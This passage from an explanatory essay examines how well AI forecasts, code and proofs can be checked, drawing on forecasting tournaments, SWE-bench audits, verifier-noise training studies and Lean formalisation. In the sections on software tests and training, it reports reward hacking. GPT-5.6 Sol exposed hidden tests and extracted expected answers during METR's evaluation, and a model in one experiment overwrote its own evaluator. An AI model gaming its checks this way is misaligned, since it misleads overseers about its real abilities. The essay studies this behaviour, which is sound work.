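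When a model trains on past questions, one question can also give away the answer to another. For example, the model may learn who won an election and then have to predict who will win the primaries. Paleka and colleagues point out that putting the questions in date order doesn't fully solve this, because the model then practises only on the near future.

### Shorter questions and other people's forecasts

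Asking about next month instead of the next decade also shortens the wait. This leaves the check as good but changes the task. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Longer horizons make forecasting harder, and they may also require different skills. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, and the standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice is much more useful for forecasts three months ahead than for forecasts twenty years ahead.

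A tester who can't wait at all might compare a forecast with those of other people. A crowd is often accurate. Metaculus reports that its community prediction, a median of all its forecasters that favours recent forecasts, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. But scoring forecasters by their agreement with a crowd rewards copying. If the crowd says 0.6 and the true chance is 0.7, Carl matches the crowd and Anna doesn't, so this check ranks Carl, the worse forecaster, above Anna on every question.

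Language models can often copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on a betting site about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people had been posting odds and explaining their reasoning since 2023. A model that has read such pages can match human accuracy without being able to forecast. To prevent this, Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots they compete against.

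### Comparing a model's forecasts with each other

The consistency checks that exposed errors in chess engines can also be used on forecasts, without a known outcome or a crowd of forecasters. Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in all, and asked them of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023. The table gives the share of cases in which the answers broke a rule badly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

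| Rule | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction, as with a sporting record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

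GPT-4 was far more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. But the rows aren't directly comparable, because each rule has its own measure of failure. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a bad failure, whereas for negation the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2. When they asked the same question four times in identical words, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the bad failures.

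Inconsistent probabilities prove that a forecaster could have done better. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and also 60% to the event not happening. Whatever happens, its two Brier scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Giving 50% both times would have guaranteed a lower, and therefore better, total of 0.50. A tester can find this fault years before the event.

As in chess, passing a consistency check doesn't prove accuracy. Carl can give every event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.4, and his forecasts will be perfectly consistent but still less accurate than Anna's. A model can also improve on one rule without becoming more consistent overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its rate of bad failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrasing.

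Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability. Their accuracy has to be checked against real outcomes.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

In the most careful comparison, Metaculus scores a team of its ten best-performing bots against ten professional forecasters. Each side's forecast counts once, when the question closes. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it, so zero means a tie.

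In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score against the professionals was −20.0, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25, or about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

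A tie in such a test does not rule out a real difference. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have given the outcome anywhere from about 5% more probability than the bots to about 2% less.

The claim that AI has overtaken people rests mainly on the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to everyone. Hindustan Times reports that an AI won it for the first time on September 5th, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Telling the Future reported, while the contest was still running, that an AI was in first place and that AIs held five of the top ten places. Bots can enter the Cup but can't win its prizes, according to Metaculus (2026).

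The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the best AI forecasts better than the best people. The entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters, and luck plays a large part in a single season. The scoring may also favour machines. Entrants earn the most points by being close to the truth for longest, so a bot that reads the news all day has an advantage over a person with a job, even if the two would make equally good forecasts from the same information. The contest against professionals removes that advantage by scoring one forecast per question, and the bots have only matched the professionals in it.

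ForecastBench supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company whose superforecasters do paid client work, disputes the claim. Its post *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. The post also reported that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on a preliminary table in March, but only one was still there in April after more questions had resolved. These figures predate the July announcement, so they don't refute it, but they show how an early verdict can reverse.

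Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that Metaculus's professionals had been beating AI "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025 but not in the two 2026 seasons. Its complaint that the Metaculus questions are all short-term is stronger. The Cup's horizon is about four months, and on questions that resolve within months, the best systems are now roughly level with the best people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

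### Forecasts that never resolve

Some forecasts, such as whether a country will enter a recession by 2030, can eventually be checked by waiting. Others are never settled, sometimes because the question turns out to be ambiguous or flawed. Even in a professionally run tournament, Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions. In other cases, nobody collects the data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking an AI whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the AI put the chance at 7%, but it also warned that the United States has no routine count of colds across the population, so people in 2040 may be unable to tell.

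Conditional forecasts often go unresolved by design. A question might ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, a prediction market refunds the bets and nobody learns whether the forecast was good. A track record therefore builds very slowly when the conditions are unlikely. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, Anna and Carl would need about 3,360 questions to get 336 that resolve.

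People ask conditional questions to learn what a decision would change, but even when the condition is met, the outcome doesn't show this. If the Democrats win and the market crashes, the economy may have been heading for a crash anyway, and its weakness may even have helped them win. Measuring the election's effect would require seeing the same country under both results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

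Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If a company cancels a project because an adviser gives it a 20% chance of success, the project never succeeds or fails, and the adviser's record includes only the projects that went ahead. Fluri and colleagues warn that their checks don't handle predictions that influence the outcome. The problem grows as people rely more on a forecaster, because they act on more of its warnings. Some warnings concern outcomes too dangerous to wait for, and people who act on them in time will never learn whether the outcome would have happened otherwise.

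## Software tests that pass wrong programs

A programmer can usually find out within seconds, and at almost no expense, whether a program passes its tests, while forecasts are hard to check because of the long wait. Running the tests on a spare computer harms nobody, and two people who test the same code normally get the same verdict. Software is weaker on soundness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

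### What fifty tests establish

Suppose a program gives the wrong output for 1% of inputs, and a tester tries it on 50 inputs chosen at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

A tester's trust in a program that passes should also depend on how many candidates were correct to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct and the other 900 are each wrong on 1% of inputs. All 100 correct programs pass, and so do about 545 of the wrong ones, so only about 16% of the programs that pass are correct.

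More tests help if the faults are common enough. With 500 tests, only about six of the 900 wrong programs pass, and 94% of all the programs that pass are correct. But if each wrong program fails on just one input in 10,000, about 856 of them pass all 500 tests. Fewer than 11% of the programs that pass are then correct, which is hardly better than before testing.

### Searching for a program that passes

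The 16% figure applies only to programs that nobody wrote or chose with the tests in mind. A model that keeps trying until something passes is using the tests to choose its program. Suppose a suite passes only one wrong program in a thousand, and the model faces a task it can't solve. A single attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes rises to 63%, and any program that passes is wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, which found that false passes limit how well this strategy can work, however much computing power is used.

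Deliberate attacks reveal many gaps in software tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. An automated attacker searched for patches (code changes) that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

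A model that can see the tests can write a program that stores the 50 expected answers and returns nonsense for every other input. That program is wrong on almost every input but always passes, whereas the program in the first example was wrong on 1% of inputs and passed 60% of the time.

Training can have a similar effect even if the model never sees the tests. It reinforces any program that passes, and because the tests stay the same, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time the model writes it.

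### What maintainers would reject

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be acceptable in ordinary work (METR, 2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes) for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 wrote the changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

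The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores (35 points without it), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

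These figures overstate how unsound the tests are. If the criterion is "this change fixes the reported problem and breaks nothing else", a change that passes the tests without fixing the problem is a false pass. A change that works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions meets the criterion, so rejecting it shows low fidelity rather than unsound tests. The maintainers rejected changes for both kinds of reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in those that passed. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

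The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is now a year old. METR also found that maintainer acceptance improved about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. It calls this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field when they were released.

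### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified also fails on completeness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

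For one problem, the tests import a function called *get_annotation*, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixes the fault correctly but gives the function another name will fail the tests. For another problem, the original developer fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen for their difficulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 if the rest have no flaws. Even that minimum is higher than the estimate of 5% to 10% from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. METR, however, had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. The findings are compatible, because METR's sample was small and included easier problems, and because a test that can reject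 correct work will also reject plenty of wrong work.

A test that requires unstated details can reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A model that passes such a test may have seen the answer, while a better programmer who had not seen it would fail.

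OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken overall.

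These faults include failures of both soundness and completeness. Some tests reject correct work, and others cover so little of the task that unfinished work passes. For 9.4% of all the problems, low coverage was the fault the engineers named most often. The figure for the agents was 4.1%. The best pass rate on the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated details or memory.

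### What cheating does to a score

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon depends heavily on how success is checked. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded by tests and about 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers.

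Cheating makes an even larger difference. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

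Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives about 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of these treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. If it had followed the rules, it might have succeeded in some of the runs counted as failures and failed in some of those counted as successes. Leaving the runs out removes all the data from several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR catching the cheating, because a run with unnoticed cheating counts as a success.

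METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### False passes and false rejections in training

Many training systems have a model make several attempts at a problem, say eight, then strengthen those that score above the group's average and weaken the rest. If one attempt is right and the check rejects it along with the seven wrong ones, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. If all eight are wrong and the check passes one, training strengthens a wrong answer. A larger share of passes is likely to be false on harder problems.

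In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when such errors slow learning and when they reverse it. In their mathematical model, the direction of learning depends only on 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong answers pass. If this difference is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, there is no learning, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a language model to write Python with artificial errors in the check, learning changed direction at zero, as predicted.

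By this standard, the 50 tests in the worked example do surprisingly well. They pass every correct program and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 0.4. A model could in theory learn from them, even though 84% of the programs they pass are wrong. A check can be useful for training even if it is far too unsound for deciding which program to install.

Experiments with random errors partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a small model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They reversed every verdict in a random 20% of the groups of attempts. The model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct verdicts, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group's verdicts reverses what the model learns from that group, but the 80% of groups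 with correct verdicts outweigh the rest. Reversing verdicts on individual attempts did more damage, and Gupta and Joshi report that doing so for 10% of attempts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

In these experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so no wrong program was rewarded consistently. A real test suite passes the same wrong program every time. If the model finds a reliable way to trigger false passes, its accuracy can collapse. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, the check wrongly passed arithmetic answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another experiment, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up doing so 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

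Ordinary gaps in a test suite may do much less harm. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, repeating the comparison five times. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the version trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without leading the model to find new ways to exploit them.

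Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the comparison covers only small models and 400 training steps. A model that can break into its test environment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can get false passes in ways that Zhang's models never used.

False rejections usually do less harm than false passes. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Rad and colleagues in which the gap was 0.3 whether most of the errors were false rejections or false passes. The model scored 16.0 in the first case and 14.6 in the second, against 20.8 with a perfect check. Cai and colleagues found a bigger difference when they trained a mathematics model with real checks. Its average score on six benchmarks was 41.1% with a strict rule-based checker and 29.6% with a lenient language-model judge, although the two checks may differ in other ways too. They raised the 41.1% average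 to 43.1% by having the judge recheck a sample of the rejected answers, using the results to estimate how often the rules rejected correct work, and adjusting the training to compensate.

### The price of stronger tests

Developers can fix many of these faults by writing better tests, and AI models now help them find bad tests. But every remedy takes away some of testing's advantages.

Adding test cases improves soundness but takes more work. To cut a wrong program's chance of passing to 5%, a tester needs about 300 random tests if the program fails on 1% of inputs, and about 30,000 if it fails on 0.01%. Some developers use formal verification instead. Every test also needs a correct expected output, and mistakes in those outputs reduce completeness. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote as repairs were defective and rejected even the reference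 solution. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that only about 48% were actually wrong.

Keeping the tests hidden prevents a model from storing the answers, but hiding them also reduces completeness if the tests require something the task description leaves out, as the *get_annotation* test did. If developers also hide which tests failed, the verdict becomes less granular, and an honest programmer has less information for fixing the program. Hiding the tests can also fail, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol exposed some of them.

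Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, including many that a person would not think to try. It takes little labour, but without a trusted program to compare outputs against, it can often detect only crashes and other obvious failures. It therefore covers more inputs but with lower fidelity. For example, a tax program can run on a billion inputs without crashing and still calculate everyone's tax wrongly. Writing a trusted program for comparison restores the fidelity, but may take almost as much labour as writing the original program.

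Human reviewers can catch faults that no test was written to find, and they can judge whether the code is clear enough to maintain. But review is slow and expensive, and reviewers agree less consistently. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged. Nobody can review every attempt a model makes in training, so developers often have people check the tests and let the tests grade the programs. Any flaw the reviewers miss then affects every later verdict. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems before selecting the 500, and the later audit still found serious flaws in 82 of them.

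## Formal proof and expert judgement, the two ends of the scale

The usual ranking puts formal proof at the top and expert judgement at the bottom. Because the two look so far apart, a single scale of verifiability should work for them if it works anywhere. A proof checker gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, while two investors can read the same business plan and reach opposite conclusions. But a checked proof may establish something other than what its author wanted, which is a problem of fidelity, and experts who agree with each other may all be wrong.

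### What a proof checker certifies

Lean checks proofs with a core program called the kernel. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Under the paper's rule, a proof passes if and only if the kernel accepts it and it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes, for example, any proof containing the word *sorry*, which makes Lean treat an unproved step as proved.

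The check is about as sound as any in existence for testing whether the statement follows from those axioms. A bug in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through. A model might also redefine a term elsewhere in the code, which would change what the statement means but not how it looks, and the collection's maintainers run separate programs to catch this. Refereeing is less reliable. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that an AI research system found a flaw in the proof of a data-privacy result from 2020 and refuted the claim with a counterexample of three items. A faithful Lean version of that proof could not have passed the check.

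Whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem is a separate question, and a small slip can create a mismatch. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A mathematician who writes *n* − 1 and forgets this may state a theorem that is false or trivially true, and Lean will accept either as a well-formed statement.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts such errors by where they enter. The translator may get a clear text wrong, the text may leave out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, or the text may not say what its author intended. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements so far, and at least 83% of the errors were mistakes in translation.

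Erdős problem 978, one of hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was originally stated without some necessary conditions. The problem is whether a polynomial of degree *k* takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. If the (*k* − 2)th power of some prime divides every value, the answer is trivially no. Any number theorist would ignore that case without comment, but a formal statement has to exclude it. Several attempts to formalise the problem led to more careful wording.

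An audit of 100 statements in the collection, ranging from simple sanity checks to solved research problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the intended problem. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, so a model would fail even if it understood the intended theorem. Three were weaker than intended, so a model could pass without proving the real theorem. The check is therefore slightly incomplete and slightly unsound as a test of what the mathematicians wanted, because of the four impossible statements and the three weak ones respectively.

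### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 are the sums of distinct powers of 3, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Bases 4 and 7 have similar lists. For these three bases, the problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of one number from each list. For instance, 30 is 13 + 17 + 0. The general problem covers any set of bases that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

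Erdős asked two versions of this question, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states both in Lean. In the version that Aristotle solved, the number 1 counts as a power of every base *d*, because *d*⁰ = 1. The version in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li allows only powers from *dᵏ* upwards, where *k* is at least 1. It also requires that the bases have no common factor. Without that condition, the bases could all be multiples of 3, and then every sum would be a multiple of 3.

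Allowing the number 1 makes the problem much easier. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, every positive whole number is a sum of different entries.

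To apply the criterion, merge the powers of all the bases into one list and pick any entry *x*. For a base *d*, let *dᵐ* be the smallest power that is at least *x*. The powers below it are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on up to *dᵐ*⁻¹, and their sum is

(*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Summing this over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) sum to at least 1. So *x* is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, and the criterion holds. In the 1996 version the list doesn't contain 1, so the argument fails at the first entry.

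In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem that Erdős had posed in two collections in 1997. But he put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition, and said it did not appear to bear on the harder version. Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it, though Bloom called this pure speculation. The easy solution does not appear in the 1996 paper, which suggests that its authors overlooked it.

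If Erdős did miswrite the problem, he did so in the 1990s, before Lean existed, and no translator could have caught the error by comparing the code with the text. Alexeev had translated the problem carefully and, according to Mindplex, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. The statement also contained an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Mathematicians still had to work out which problem Aristotle had solved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had asked for this on the day the news broke, before "everyone goes crazy".

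Aristotle also found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in how the problem was translated into a formal statement, according to a post by the mathematician John Baez.

A prover that works through a large collection will tend to solve the faulty statements first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 open problems are accidentally trivial in their Lean versions, and a system can solve all of those but only 1% of the other 980. The kernel will accept about 30 proofs, and two thirds of them will settle the wrong problem, even though only 2% of the statements were faulty. The same thing happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes a weak test suite. This effect probably explains why DeepMind's regular attempts to prove or disprove the whole collection turn up mainly faulty statements. The maintainers use these attempts to find errors and inspect every claimed solution of an open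 problem by hand.

Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. The Lean proof used the statement already in DeepMind's collection, with changes only to technical details such as notation, so OpenAI can't have chosen a statement to suit its proof. But the theorem is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which the official prize problem allows, and it doesn't cover a fluid without one.

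Software specifications can go wrong in more ways, because they include assumptions about machines, networks and other programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results to users. The proofs were valid, but the bugs arose because assumptions behind the proofs didn't hold, mostly at the points where verified code met unverified code.

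### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

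About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

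OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions.

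Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total. Mathematicians will have to read those.

Results with Lean proofs also need expert judgement. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification. If OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for all 30, he wouldn't have had to check their logic, but he would still have had to decide which ones mattered.

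### Checking a proof and writing one

A computer can check a Lean proof without human labour, but writing the proof can take a lot of work, which the usual ranking of domains tends to leave out. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,923 research problems that mathematicians have solved in ordinary prose, and only 42.2% have a known formal proof. The rest can't be formally checked until someone formalizes their solutions.

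AI is reducing the effort of writing formal proofs, partly because checking them is so quick. On a fixed set of 100 statements, half of which were research problems that had already been solved, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write the whole proof in one go and 68% when it could work in several rounds with Lean's tools. A model that gets an error message within moments can correct the faulty step and try again, which a mathematician waiting months for a referee's report can't do.

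Open problems are much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). If it had used the whole budget every time, each solution would have cost about $10,000. The Navier–Stokes proof reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

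Most of that effort went into finding the argument rather than putting it into Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures as 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, so the formal stage took about a sixth of the time. Someone who already has a prose proof would still have to formalise it before Lean could check it. Checking a Lean file takes almost no effort, but checking an ordinary paper requires either translating it into Lean or having an expert read it. Epoch AI describes checking prose proofs as extremely labour-intensive.

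### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well

The bottom of the scale varies just as much. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike described research tasks as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses his distinction. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

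Bowkis and colleagues add a second axis, how easy a task is to supervise. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of colour and shape make a bus. But it is easy to supervise, since people can see at a glance whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Researchers at the same institute argue that much of the research needed to make advanced AI safe is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

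Asking a person whether a photograph shows a bus is a very good check. The verdict takes about a second and costs almost nothing, other people will agree with it, and a mistake harms nobody. The check also has excellent fidelity, because people want to know whether the picture shows what they would call a bus. A ranking that puts all fuzzy tasks at the bottom would place this check below a unit test that covers only a small part of what a program's users need.

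The bus example also shows that fuzziness combines two properties that don't always occur together. Bowkis and colleagues define fuzzy tasks partly by the lack of a clear criterion and partly by the possibility of expert disagreement, but people seldom disagree about buses. In the table, both properties are separate from whether the judges are right.

| Task | Is there a clear criterion? | Do judges agree? | Are they right? |
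|---|---|---|---|
| Check a Lean proof of a given statement | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
| Recognise a bus in a picture | No | Yes | Almost always |
| Referee a long prose proof | Yes | Often | Often, but they can miss flaws |
| Say in 1880 whether light needs a medium | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Say what a research paper implies | No | Often not | Sometimes nobody knows |

Refereeing a long proof is hard to place on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. The criterion is clear, since each step either follows or doesn't. But the task can be hard to supervise, because a reader who is tired or shares the author's blind spot will miss the step that fails.

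### Agreement without correctness

The question about light comes from Bowkis and colleagues. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to fill space and carry light waves. Bowkis and colleagues say there was no evidence for it. That is a little harsh, because light does behave like a wave, and every other wave known at the time travelled through something. But physicists agreed because they had all reasoned from the same assumption, that a wave needs something to travel through, so experts polled in 1880 would have confidently given the wrong answer.

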